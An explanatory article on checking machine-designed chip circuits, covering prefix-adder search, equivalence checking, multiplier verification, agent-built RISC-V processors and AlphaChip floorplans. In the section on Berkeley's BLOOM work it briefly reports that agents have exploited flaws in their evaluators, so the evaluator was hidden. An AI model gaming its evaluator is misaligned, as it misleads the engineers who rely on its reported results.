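*PrefixGPT* (Ding, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that needs no repair step. It builds a graph one node at a time, much as a language model writes text, and a filter blocks any node that would break the rules. The researchers compared it with PrefixRL, using 100,000 evaluations per trial. The product of area and delay for its best 48-bit adder was 15.1% lower than for PrefixRL's, but only 7.7% lower than for the best from ArithTree, another search method. They took these measurements after logic synthesis, so the figures don't include the effects of laying out the wires.

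Ding and colleagues also switched the filter off, and nearly 100% of the graphs were still legal, which shows how well the network had learned the rules. That rate would still not be good enough for a chip. With the filter on, every graph is legal as long as the filter itself works.

PrefixAgent goes further in separating the model's choices from the changes to the circuit. A language model selects which blocks to regroup, and conventional software carries out each change. For input bits that arrive at different times, Zuo and colleagues report 64-bit adders 13% to 14% smaller than those from their own version of PrefixRL. However, they allowed PrefixRL only 5,000 samples for each delay target, a small fraction of its original training. In an earlier system, a language model wrote out the whole graph. When Zuo and colleagues tried to reproduce that system, it mostly returned ripple adders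 or copies of its starting design, and it produced no valid new structures above 16 bits.

Zuo and colleagues' comparison with a commercial synthesis tool is probably more useful to a reviewer. Their adders took up 3% to 6% less area at about the same delay, a much smaller saving than the 25% that Nvidia reported. The tools, manufacturing processes and input timings all differed, so both figures could be correct. They also put their adders into a grid of 256 multiply-and-add units, similar in kind to the one in a TPU, which reduced the area of the whole grid by 1% to 3%.

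### Where the guarantee ends

The algebra proves that a legal graph adds correctly, but it doesn't prove that the chip does. Several human-written programs turn the graph into the chip's gates, and any of them could contain bugs.

The repair step is one of them. To find the right-hand half of a node, it takes the lowest column of the left-hand half and subtracts 1. If a programmer subtracted 2 by mistake, the irregular adder might build 5:0 from 5:3 and 1:0, leaving out column 2. The sum of 45 and 23 would still be correct, because a carry happens to leave column 1 as well as column 2. But 58 + 2 would give 124 instead of 60, since column 2 should have absorbed the carry. A handful of tests could easily miss this, and the faulty adder might even earn a higher reward because its path is shorter.

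The circuit generator could also introduce errors. Roy and colleagues' generator alternates between types of gate that invert their signals, so it has to track which signals are inverted. In an irregular graph, a node's two inputs can come from different stages, one inverted and the other not. If the generator failed to correct the mismatch, a legal graph would become a circuit that gives wrong answers.

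Later synthesis steps change the gates again. Resizing a gate or adding a buffer should not change what the circuit computes, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that the software did it correctly. In their commercial test, Roy and colleagues also let the tool rework some of the adder's logic gates. Equivalence checking can catch an error from any of these stages because engineers can compare the circuit with an obvious reference, a + b. Jayasuriya and colleagues proved that their final adders matched this reference for all 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, then repeated the proof after software had mapped the design to real cells. Nvidia doesn't describe how it verified the circuits in Hopper.

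Multipliers are harder to build this way, but any legal arrangement of their small adders gives the correct product. A multiplier first produces many one-bit products, then uses small adders to reduce each column to at most two bits, and finishes with a prefix adder. A small adder that takes three bits from a column returns one bit to that column and one to the next, where it counts double, so the total value stays the same.

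Keeping the arrangement legal is the difficult part, because removing a small adder from one column also changes the number of bits in the next. Xue, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AC-Refiner*, generate multipliers with a diffusion model, the kind of network that produces images. They acknowledge that the model "cannot perfectly guarantee structural integrity", so they repair its output through a series of small changes. Each change can create new errors, but their full method took an average of seven steps to repair a 64-bit design. Designs from a different kind of network sometimes could not be repaired. Xue and colleagues formally verified their multipliers before synthesis, so their check wouldn't catch a mistake introduced during synthesis.

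Most of a chip has no comparable rule. A memory controller, for example, has to follow a long specification and has no single operator that engineers can regroup freely. Systems that use language models to search general RTL therefore have to test whether each candidate works correctly, as *POET* (2026) describes. *EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 98.1% and 92% on two sets of Verilog design problems. It describes these as the best published results at the time, but some of the designs still failed.

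Engineers can extend the adder approach to some of these circuits by starting with a correct design and allowing only changes that preserve its function. Zuo and colleagues used this method to create training examples for PrefixAgent, allowing only changes based on associativity, and they note that other researchers have applied it to arithmetic RTL more broadly. However, each new kind of change needs its own proof that it preserves function, and the search can reach only designs that the permitted changes can produce.

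## Proving that an unfamiliar circuit computes the right function

An adder has a one-line specification, a + b, and Nvidia could limit its search to circuits that meet it. For most machine-made changes, a reviewer has only the old circuit, the new circuit and a claim that they do the same thing. Testing is a poor way to check that claim, even when the machine has removed only one bit.

### Removing one bit from an accumulator

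AI chips spend much of their time adding up products. For example, a circuit called an accumulator might multiply 128 pairs of signed eight-bit numbers and add the results. Each number ranges from −128 to 127, so the largest possible product is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384. If all 128 products are that large, the sum is 2,097,152, or 2²¹. The largest signed 22-bit number is 2,097,151, so the accumulator needs 23 bits.

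Now suppose a machine search proposes a 22-bit version, which needs a smaller register and a shorter final adder. If the inputs always stay between −127 and 127, the largest product is 16,129 and the sum can't exceed 2,064,512, so the smaller circuit always works. If −128 is allowed, it fails in exactly one case, when all 256 inputs are −128. The sum then wraps round, and the circuit outputs −2,097,152 instead of 2,097,152. Changing any one input to −127 lowers the sum by 128, which is enough for it to fit in 22 bits.

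The inputs contain 2,048 bits in total, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible combinations, a number with 617 digits. A computer that had run a billion random tests every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have missed the one that fails. An engineer who tried extreme values would probably find it within minutes, because setting every input to its minimum is an obvious test. But this approach works only when someone can guess which inputs might cause a failure, and a machine-designed circuit may fail on a rare combination with no obvious pattern.

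### Turning the comparison into one question

Equivalence checking avoids the guesswork. The checker first feeds the same inputs to both circuits. It then compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when the two bits differ, and joins all those results with OR gates. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. It has a single output, which is 1 whenever the old and new circuits disagree about anything. (For the accumulator, the checker would first extend the 22-bit result to 23 bits by copying its sign bit.)

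A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for inputs that make this output 1. If it finds some, the engineer has a specific case where the two circuits give different results. If it proves that there are none, the circuits match for every input. If it runs out of time or memory first, the engineer still doesn't know whether they match.

One column of an adder is small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs are the bits a and b and the incoming carry c, and the prefix adders described earlier compute its outgoing carry as:

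(a AND b) OR ((a XOR b) AND c)

Suppose a machine replaces the XOR with an OR gate, which is usually smaller. The two gates differ only when a and b are both 1, and then the first bracket is already 1, so both versions send a carry. The miter's output can therefore never be 1, and the replacement is safe for the carry, though the sum digit still needs the XOR. If the machine had used AND instead, the solver would have returned a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, where the old circuit sends a carry and the new one doesn't.

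A SAT solver works in a similar way on a larger scale. It turns each gate into a few short logical rules, assigns a value to some signal, and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause as a new rule. One new rule can exclude an enormous number of input combinations, so the solver can cover all 2²⁰⁴⁸ without trying each one.

An engineer may still need to help with the accumulator by splitting up the proof, because a solver that works only on gates can have trouble with arguments about the size of numbers. A single product has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so it's easy to show that none gives more than 16,384. Seven layers of adders sum the products in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the limit, so the total can't exceed 2,097,152.

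Specialised programs can reason about whole adders instead of separate gates. *Verified Implementation of an Efficient Term-Rewriting Algorithm for Multiplier Verification on ACL2* (2022) describes one that verifies multipliers for 1,024-bit numbers within minutes. It is just as fast on dot products of a similar size, the kind of sum the accumulator computes. However, it is designed for circuits whose adder modules are still distinguishable from the rest of the circuit. The convention of dividing a design into recognisable modules can therefore make it easier to verify.

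### What the proof assumes about the inputs

If the chip never sends −128 to the accumulator, the engineer can give the solver that fact as an assumption. The solver then ignores every input combination that includes −128, and it can prove the 22-bit version equivalent to the 23-bit one. But the proof holds only if −128 never reaches the accumulator, so somebody also has to show that the circuit or software supplying the numbers can't produce it.

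The assumption can be weaker than "no input is ever −128". In an AI chip, one number in each pair is often a weight, a value stored in the AI model. If the weights never go below −127, the sum fits in 22 bits whatever the other numbers are. Even a single input that can never be −128 would be enough. A reviewer should ask for the weakest assumption that makes the proof work, since the rest of the chip then has less to guarantee.

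Bad assumptions can make a faulty circuit pass. If one assumption requires an input to be above 100 and another requires it to be below 50, no value satisfies both. The solver will then correctly report that it found no difference, as it would for any two circuits. Engineers can catch this by having the solver find at least one input that satisfies all the assumptions. They can also simulate the whole chip and flag any assumption that fails.

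The assumptions need to stay with the circuit's documentation, so that a later team can check them before reusing the circuit.

### When the machine moves logic across a clock tick

Equivalence checkers usually pair each register in the old design with one in the new design, then compare the logic between registers. This method stops working when logic is moved from one side of a register to the other, a change engineers call retiming. Designers do this to balance the work between clock ticks, and a search that rewards speed is likely to do it too.

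Cornell's incrementer stores its input and then adds 1. A retimed version could add 1 first and store the result. When the input is 7, the original register holds 7 and the retimed one holds 8, but both circuits output 8. A check that compares the registers one by one would report a mismatch even though the outputs are the same.

A sequential equivalence check instead follows the circuits over several clock ticks. Here it can use the fact that the new register always holds one more than the old one. The engineer proves that this is true after a reset, and that if it's true at one tick, it's true at the next. Cornell's register resets to 0, so the circuit outputs 1. If the retimed version also resets its register to 0, it wrongly outputs 0 until the first input arrives, so its register has to reset to 1.

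Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning in *NotSoTiny* to judge Verilog written by language models. Their check compares both designs from reset, assumes they agree at one tick, and tries to prove they agree at the next, up to a limit of 30 ticks. They warn that it could miss bugs that take longer to appear. For instance, a 16-bit counter that goes wrong at its highest value needs 65,535 ticks to reach it from zero. Raising the limit requires much more computation.

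Some changes also delay the output by one clock cycle. The new circuit is then not strictly equivalent to the old one, but an engineer can compare its output with the old circuit's output from one cycle earlier. The proof doesn't establish whether the rest of the chip can tolerate the delay.

### The price of an unfamiliar structure

Checkers save a lot of work by finding internal signals that match between the two circuits. A common method starts by simulating both circuits on random inputs and noting which signals always agree. The SAT solver then tries to prove each match, starting near the inputs. When a proof succeeds, the checker treats the two signals as one in later proofs. When the circuits are similar, this leaves little to prove at the outputs.

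An unusual structure can leave the checker with few matching signals. In the adder column above, the XOR and OR gates don't match, but the carries do, so the checker loses only one matching point. A machine-designed circuit may group its operations so differently that a long stretch has no matching signals, and the solver has to prove the whole stretch in one step.

*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared a software-optimised 64-bit multiplier with seven correct reference multipliers. The multiplier finished with a Brent-Kung adder before it was optimised, and the references differed from one another only in their final adders.

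| Final adder in the reference | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| Brent-Kung (the same) | 3.0 seconds |
| Serial prefix | 3.2 seconds |
| Ripple-carry | 3.4 seconds |
| Carry-skip | 3.4 seconds |
| Ladner-Fischer | 33 seconds |
| Kogge-Stone | 232 seconds |
| Carry look-ahead | 5,083 seconds |

All the reference circuits compute the same product, so differences in structure alone made one proof take nearly 1,700 times as long as another. How strange a circuit looks to an engineer is a poor guide to proof time. A ripple-carry adder looks nothing like a Brent-Kung adder but hardly slowed the checker, while the proof for a carry look-ahead adder, another textbook design, took 85 minutes. Differences in the middle of the multiplier were worse, and all three mismatched comparisons timed out when the researchers changed how the reference added up its one-bit products.

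To verify an optimised multiplier, ReVEAL first uses a neural network to examine parts of the circuit and predict which known design it came from. It then picks a reference of that type from a library of verified multipliers and runs an ordinary equivalence check between the two. A wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof. With three predictions running in parallel, ReVEAL proved 255 correct out of 256 optimised multipliers, of which half were 64-bit and half 128-bit.

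The library contains 64 combinations of known parts for each size, and the researchers didn't test multipliers with machine-designed final adders. A reference with a similar adder might be close enough, since they found that an exact match isn't always necessary, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. Proving an adder correct on its own is a much smaller problem, and researchers have done so for machine-designed 32-bit adders, covering every input.

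### Checking multipliers with algebra

Multipliers are hard for SAT solvers, so researchers have developed a different method, which needs no second circuit. It represents every gate as a formula on the numbers 0 and 1. AND becomes xy, NOT becomes 1 − x, OR becomes x + y − xy, and XOR becomes x + y − 2xy. The specification is also a formula, in which the output, read as a number, minus the product of the two inputs must equal zero. The checker starts at the outputs and replaces each signal with the formula for its gate until only the inputs are left. The multiplier is correct if the resulting formula simplifies to zero.

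A half adder, which adds two bits a and b, shows how this works. Its carry c is ab and its sum bit s is a + b − 2ab. Since the carry is worth 2, the specification is 2c + s − a − b = 0. Substituting the two formulas gives:

2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − a − b = 0

If the circuit wrongly used OR for the sum bit, s would be a + b − ab, and the term ab would be left over. That term equals 1 only when a and b are both 1, so the engineer can see that those inputs expose the fault, making the half adder output 3 for 1 + 1.

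In a large circuit, the terms of the formula may not cancel until very late. Carry look-ahead adders compute carries from long combinations of AND and OR, and each OR adds another product to the formula. Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen note in *Avoiding Big Integers* (2026) that the intermediate formulas for multipliers often reach millions of terms.

One way around this is to replace the difficult part of the multiplier, its final adder, with a simpler adder. In a 2019 method by Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers, a SAT solver proves that the two adders are equivalent, and the algebra program then works with the simpler one. This depends on finding the final adder, which is hard after synthesis has merged it with the surrounding logic. Chen and colleagues tested AMulet2, which uses this kind of substitution, on 128 optimised 64-bit multipliers, and it solved 11. RevSCA-2.0, which Mahzoon, Große and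 Drechsler developed to find adders hidden in optimised circuits, solved 80.

Hofstadler and colleagues ran six programs on 207 correct multipliers, with a limit of five minutes each. Of these multipliers, 192 were 64-bit designs with clearly separate parts, and the other 15 had been heavily optimised. DynPhaseOrderOpt, which chooses the order of its substitutions as it runs, solved all 15 optimised circuits but failed on 19 of the others, 14 of which had carry look-ahead final adders. AMulet2 solved all 192 designs with separate parts but not all the optimised ones. The older programs didn't solve any additional circuits when given more time.

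Only the researchers' own program, TalisMan2.0, solved all 207 circuits. It takes a piece of the circuit, samples the values its signals can have, and guesses a simple equation that fits them, such as the half adder's 2c + s = a + b. A SAT solver then proves the equation or returns a counterexample, which the program uses to improve its guess. If this takes too much computation, the program goes back to substituting one gate at a time. Run time still depended on the final adder, with one multiplier taking 5 seconds with a ripple-carry adder and another taking 88 seconds with a carry look-ahead adder.

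Their experiment also shows that random testing can fail inside a proof tool. A signal that is 1 only when n inputs are all 1 has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being 1 in a random sample, so it usually looks like a constant 0, and the program guesses the wrong equation. When the researchers went back to random inputs, their program failed on 24 multipliers that it had solved with a better sampler.

These methods still apply mostly to multipliers, although *Arisca* (2026) extends the algebra to circuits that combine multiplication and addition, such as the accumulator. The algebra can't be applied to a memory controller, which has no formula of this kind to cancel.

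### Getting help from a machine, and checking the checker

Language models can suggest matching points that a checker has missed. In *RTLREX* (2026), a model proposes which signals in a netlist correspond to expressions in the RTL, and conventional tools try to prove each suggestion. The proved matches break one hard proof into several easier ones. If the tools can't settle a case, RTLREX rightly reports it as unknown. A model that predicts directly whether two circuits are equivalent is less useful, because its answer is only a statistical judgement. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) says such a predictor can filter candidates but can't replace the proof, and calls the use of language models in equivalence checking "relatively immature".

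A team can also make the proof easier by asking for the intermediate versions from the machine's search. If the machine reached its design through 20 edits that each preserved the function, an engineer can prove each version equivalent to the one before it. Each proof is easier because consecutive versions share most of their signals, and if all 20 succeed, the final design computes the same function as the first. This method fails if one edit broke the circuit and a later one repaired it, but the failed proofs show the engineer which steps to examine.

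Proof programs also have bugs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RevSCA-2.0 reported nine correct multipliers as faulty because it had misidentified some of their parts. That kind of mistake wastes time, but approving a faulty circuit would be much more dangerous, so some solvers record every step of their proofs for a separate program to check. ReVEAL can provide these records for both its references and the final comparison.

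Chen and colleagues also tested ReVEAL's final comparison on faulty circuits, which it detected in 0.05 seconds on average. But they made these circuits by rewiring three gates and kept only those whose errors showed up in random simulation, so the result is little evidence of how quickly the comparison would find a fault like the accumulator's.

### How a familiar design got past the tests

Accepting only familiar structures would not guarantee a correct circuit. The Pentium, an Intel processor from 1993, had a flaw in its division circuit even though it used a method that engineers had known since the 1950s. At each step, the chip used the leading digits of the divisor and of the amount still to be divided to look up the next digit of the answer in a table. Five entries in the table contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

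Most divisions never used those entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give an inaccurate answer, so a billion random tests would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the problem. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, came across it in 1994 while calculating with prime numbers. In the best-known example, the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel offered replacements and took a $475 million charge.

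A reviewer who knew the division method would have recognised the Pentium's version as standard practice. The mistake was in the contents of its lookup table, which nobody can judge from the general structure. An equivalence check between the gates and the RTL would also have passed if both had the same wrong entries. A proof against the definition of division would have exposed the mistake, because it has to show that the answer times the divisor, plus a small enough remainder, equals the original number.

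Chip companies afterwards moved toward formal proof. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used ACL2, the same proof system that the 2022 multiplier work uses, to prove the division routine correct for AMD's K5, a rival to the Pentium. Intel added proofs for its own arithmetic circuits. In 2009, Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal proof had become the main check on the part of the Core i7 that carries out its basic operations, and that the team had entirely dropped conventional coverage-driven testing there. Human engineers designed these circuits, so a company that demands the same proof for a machine-designed circuit is not asking for anything unusual.

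### When a machine also writes the reference

A division circuit can be checked against the mathematical definition of division, but most circuits have no such fixed reference. A language model may now write the RTL, the tests, and the model of correct behaviour that supplies the expected answers, so a single misunderstanding can affect all three.

The customer might want the incrementer to wrap round to 0 when it adds 1 to 255. A language model may instead write RTL that keeps the output at 255, along with a test that checks for 255. The circuit would then pass the test and its gates would match the RTL, even though it doesn't do what the customer wanted. The same thing could happen with the 22-bit accumulator if the model that removed the bit also wrote tests without any −128s.

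Ghorab and colleagues provide some evidence of how much tests can miss. They collected designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that lets students and hobbyists have small chips made, and removed one module at a time. They then had language models write the missing module using only the surrounding code. In an experiment with three models, 95% to 97% of the code that compiled also passed the projects' own tests. But when the generated modules were checked for equivalence with the originals, the best of 11 models succeeded on only 23% of the tasks, even though 87% of its code was valid Verilog.

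The tests explain much of the gap. The median project's tests ran about 67% of the code and contained one statement checking whether a result was right. Only about a quarter of the projects had tests that ran at least 80% of the code and included more than one such check.

Equivalence checking probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The models had no written specification, so some may have produced a sensible module that behaved differently from the original in cases that didn't matter. A correct module with a different structure could also fail because the proof didn't finish. When the researchers first ran their script on each original module against itself, only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks passed, and they discarded the rest. The models were also open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the tests would still be weak, and a company that relied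 on them would have accepted a lot of code that nobody had shown to be correct.

A formal proof needs a trusted reference, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out. If the reference is faulty, proving that a new circuit is equivalent to it shows only that the new circuit has the same fault. Even published references can be wrong. Hsin and colleagues, whose evolutionary search accepts a design once it passes every test, found inconsistencies in the reference circuits and problem descriptions of VerilogEval v2, a widely used set of Verilog problems, and had to prepare a corrected version.

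*CktFormalizer* (2026) has a language model write circuits in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The model can then revise a circuit and try to prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. Because Lean rejects any faulty step, it is much safer to let a machine write the proof. A person still has to read the statement being proved and confirm that the original circuit does what the customer wanted.

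### Processors designed by agents

Several teams reported in 2025 and 2026 that AI agents, language models that use tools and work through many steps, had designed or rebuilt whole processors. All the accounts come from the developers. A reviewer can check a processor against a public document, the instruction set, which defines what each instruction must do. Several of the teams used RISC-V, an open instruction set with simulators that people wrote long before these projects.

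*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the most independent agent. All three work for Verkor, which built the agent. Starting from a 219-word description, it produced a simple RISC-V processor in 12 hours, from RTL to finished layout. The agent wrote its own tests, but the description required it to compare the processor's behaviour with that of Spike, an established RISC-V simulator.

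That comparison caught a serious bug. After a jump, the processor executed an instruction that it had already fetched and should have discarded, which wrote a wrong value to a register. The processor's register writes didn't match Spike's, and the agent traced the mismatch to its cause. The agent had also written long reviews of its own design, one of which approved the multiplier "with minor concerns" after working through seven scenarios. A reviewer should give the match with Spike much more weight, because the people who wrote Spike didn't share the agent's misunderstandings. The match still covers only the programs that the agent ran, and Krishna and colleagues report neither a formal proof nor a manufactured chip.

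In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents improve BOOM, a RISC-V processor that people had developed for more than a decade and that executes instructions out of order to save time. The team reports that the agents' version completed a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast. The two versions only have to produce the same results when they run the same programs. An equivalence check that compared them at every clock tick would have been no use, because the agents were meant to change what happens at each tick.

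The Berkeley team therefore ran short instruction tests on each version, followed by 128 program extracts. The agents couldn't see or change the system that judged them, because earlier work had shown agents exploiting flaws in their evaluators. The team loaded the best design into a reprogrammable chip and ran the complete programs on it, over 30 trillion instructions. That is far more testing than any of the other projects report. But ordinary programs repeat the same patterns billions of times, and a processor that reorders instructions can fail on a rare coincidence, such as an interrupt arriving while two memory accesses conflict. The instruction count doesn't show how many such coincidences the tests covered.

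*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo project with closer human supervision. Agents developed a basic processor into one that can handle three instructions at once. In the functional tests, software compared every completed instruction with a model of the instruction set written in Python. Itoh and Kadomoto don't say who wrote that model. If the agents did, it provides much less independent evidence than Spike would, because they could have made the same mistake about the instruction set in both the model and the processor.

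One of their processors also had a problem that a short test missed. After the agents changed its prediction circuits, it ran faster in a ten-round benchmark. In a longer run, it stayed slightly faster until round 238, then became about 10% slower and never recovered, because an entry in one of its predictors had got stuck. This affected only speed, but a bug that gave wrong answers after a similarly slow build-up would also have passed the short test.

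In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had an agent write both the hardware code and the tests for two simple processors. Engineers guided the agent, especially during debugging. Because the same agent wrote the code and the tests, the engineers are the main independent check, and their contribution depends on how closely they read the tests.

A reviewer can measure how well machine-written tests detect faults by planting some in the design and counting how many the tests catch. Some of these faults should affect the output only in rare cases. If the accumulator's tests still pass after somebody removes the 23rd bit, they never included the one case where that bit matters.

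## Checking that the score measures chip quality: Google's machine-made floorplans

A chip can compute the right function and still be too slow or use too much power. Moving a memory block across the silicon doesn't change what the circuit computes, so an equivalence proof can't help a reviewer choose between two floorplans. The reviewer has to compare measurements instead. A search program tries too many floorplans to measure each one, so it uses a proxy cost, a quickly computed score that stands in for final power, performance and area.

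In Nvidia's adder experiments, designs that did well on a quick formula could perform worse than a 1960 design after synthesis, which is one reason to distrust such scores. AlphaChip, Google's system for placing macros, allows a fuller check because outside researchers have run it and measured the finished layouts.

### How AlphaChip places macros

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaChip lays out a block of a chip. It divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, a neural network gives every square a probability of being chosen, and a filter removes squares where the macro would overlap another or crowd the area too much. After the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells, grouped into a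 few thousand clusters. It treats the connections as springs that pull connected parts towards each other.

AlphaChip gets no reward until everything is in place. The reward is then the negative of the proxy cost, so a lower cost earns a higher reward:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The program estimates a wire's length by drawing the smallest rectangle around everything the wire connects, then adding the rectangle's width and height. A rectangle 6 units wide and 4 tall gives an estimate of about 10. Congestion estimates how much of the routing space the wires will need in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

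The weights on congestion (λ) and density (γ) have changed over time. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both to 0.01 in 2021 and also imposed a hard limit on density. The code Google released later defaults to 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Outside researchers used 0.5 for both, on advice from Google engineers. Costs calculated with different weights can't be compared.

The proxy cost can be computed quickly enough for the tens of thousands of examples that AlphaChip needs, but learning from a single reward at the end of each placement is slow. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning rewards from expert layouts instead.

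AlphaChip tends to keep macros near the edges, as human designers do, but it doesn't always line them up in the usual straight rows. Mirhoseini and Goldie's *ML for Chip Floorplanning* compares a human layout of one TPU block with a machine layout that has "smoother, rounder macro placements". The machine layout's macros form a ring around the standard cells, which keeps the cells in the middle fairly close to all the macros. The machine layout took 24 hours, while the human one took six to eight weeks. It needed 55.42 metres of wire, 2.9% less than the human layout, but had 1,789 violations of the routing rules, compared with 1,766. Engineers would have had to fix the violations in either layout before production.

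### What Google measured

Timing is the hardest of the final measurements to predict from a floorplan. Slack is the time a signal has to reach its destination minus the time it takes, so negative slack means the signal arrives too late. If the addition in Cornell's incrementer took 0.4 nanoseconds, its slack would be +0.6 nanoseconds with a one-nanosecond clock and −0.1 nanoseconds with a 0.3-nanosecond clock.

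Engineers usually report two figures for a whole block. Worst negative slack is the slack of the latest signal. Total negative slack is the sum of the slacks at every destination where a signal arrives late. If signals reach three destinations with slacks of +0.1, −0.2 and −0.05 nanoseconds, the worst negative slack is −0.2 nanoseconds and the total is −0.25, because the early signal isn't counted.

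Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human engineers on five TPU blocks, each containing up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Commercial software placed the standard cells around each set of macros and estimated the routing.

| Block | Worst slack, AlphaChip / human (ps) | Total negative slack, AlphaChip / human (ns) | Wire, AlphaChip / human (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
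| 1 | −84 / −136 | −23.3 / −47.6 | 51.29 / 51.12 |
| 2 | −59 / −75 | −170.0 / −98.1 | 59.11 / 62.92 |
| 3 | −11 / −18 | −2.2 / −0.2 | 20.80 / 20.74 |
| 4 | −52 / −58 | −0.7 / −17.9 | 28.50 / 29.16 |
| 5 | −68 / −107 | −141.0 / −97.2 | 36.59 / 37.99 |

AlphaChip's worst slack was better than that of the human layouts on all five blocks, but its total slack was worse on three. It used less wire on three blocks and less power on three. Its most striking result was on block 2, where it used 16% less area, although its total slack there was much worse. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, which is fair if a total slack of −170 counts as comparable to −98.1.

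Google's researchers ran AlphaChip themselves but received the human results from the TPU design team, which may have used a slightly different version of the software. They also measured the layouts before final routing. The often-quoted time of under six hours is for adapting AlphaChip to a new block and excludes 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks.

In the same paper, AlphaChip beat RePlAce, a leading academic placement program. RePlAce ran in under an hour on one processor, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts unusable for three of the five blocks because of poor timing or congestion.

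AlphaChip also beat simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. It sometimes keeps a change that worsens the score, which helps it move on from layouts that no single change would improve, but it does so less often as the run goes on. A setting called the temperature controls how likely it is to accept a worse layout. If a change worsens the score by 0.001, annealing accepts it 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.001 and almost never at 0.0001. Google's version of annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more estimated wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, even though it used more computing than AlphaChip.

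Google has since used AlphaChip on many more blocks. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p, 25 in Trillium (the sixth TPU generation) and 7 in Axion (Google's general-purpose processor). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and says they improved with each TPU generation. Its evidence is the average reduction in wirelength compared with the TPU design team's layouts. Wirelength is also part of AlphaChip's score, and Google DeepMind doesn't publish timing or power for the same blocks.

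Google's best evidence may be a study it has never published in full. In May 2020, engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. It beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Ranking by final measurements avoids the problem of the proxy cost. But Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent a public comparison with the commercial programs, so outsiders can't see how large the differences were or check how well the engineers set up those programs.

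### An outside test on two processor designs

The most thorough outside test is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They first posted it in 2023, and a journal accepted a much-revised version in December 2025. The revised study uses three open-source designs. Ariane, a small processor, has 133 macros of one size. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220 macros of six sizes. MemPool Group, part of a many-core processor, has 324 macros of four sizes and over 2.5 million standard cells.

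The researchers laid out each design in 45-nanometre, 12-nanometre and 7-nanometre technology, which gave nine cases. The 7-nanometre version uses ASAP7, an academic model of a manufacturing process. They ran six main placers:

- AlphaChip, trained from scratch on each design
- AlphaChip, starting from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024
- simulated annealing
- RePlAce
- a commercial placer from Cadence, a large vendor of design software
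- human experts at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego

After each placer positioned the macros, the same Cadence software placed the cells, built the clock tree and routed the wires, so the researchers had both the proxy cost and detailed final measurements for every layout. The table gives the results for the two larger designs at 45 nanometres. A lower proxy cost is better, and so is a total negative slack closer to zero.

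| Placer | BlackParrot proxy cost | BlackParrot total slack (ns) | MemPool proxy cost | MemPool total slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | −3,012.8 | 1.175 | −5.9 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | −1,486.5 | 1.108 | −32.1 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | −356.2 | 1.581 | −1.0 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203.4 | 1.280 | −47.7 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | −868.0 | 1.693 | −7.3 |
| Human | 1.263 | −321.9 | 1.715 | −11.9 |

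On BlackParrot, the annealing layout had the best proxy cost but the worst total slack, while the human layout had the worst proxy cost but the best total slack. A reviewer who chose by proxy cost would have picked the layout with the most serious timing problem.

The latest signal was 230 picoseconds late in the machine-made layout and 97 picoseconds late in the human one. Late signals in the machine-made layout added up to 3,012.8 nanoseconds of delay, so at least 13,000 signals must have been late. Neither layout met the 1.3-nanosecond clock target, but without further repairs the human one could run about 10% faster.

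A rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree, from +1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. On BlackParrot, annealing ranks first on proxy cost and sixth on slack, a difference of 5. The differences for the other five placers, in the order of the table, are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 5. The squares of all six add up to 64. For n placers, the formula is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 384 ÷ 210 ≈ −0.83

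For MemPool, the squared rank differences add up to 42 and the rank correlation is −0.20. Pre-trained AlphaChip had the best proxy cost but the fifth-best slack. Cadence's placer had the best slack but ranked fourth on proxy cost.

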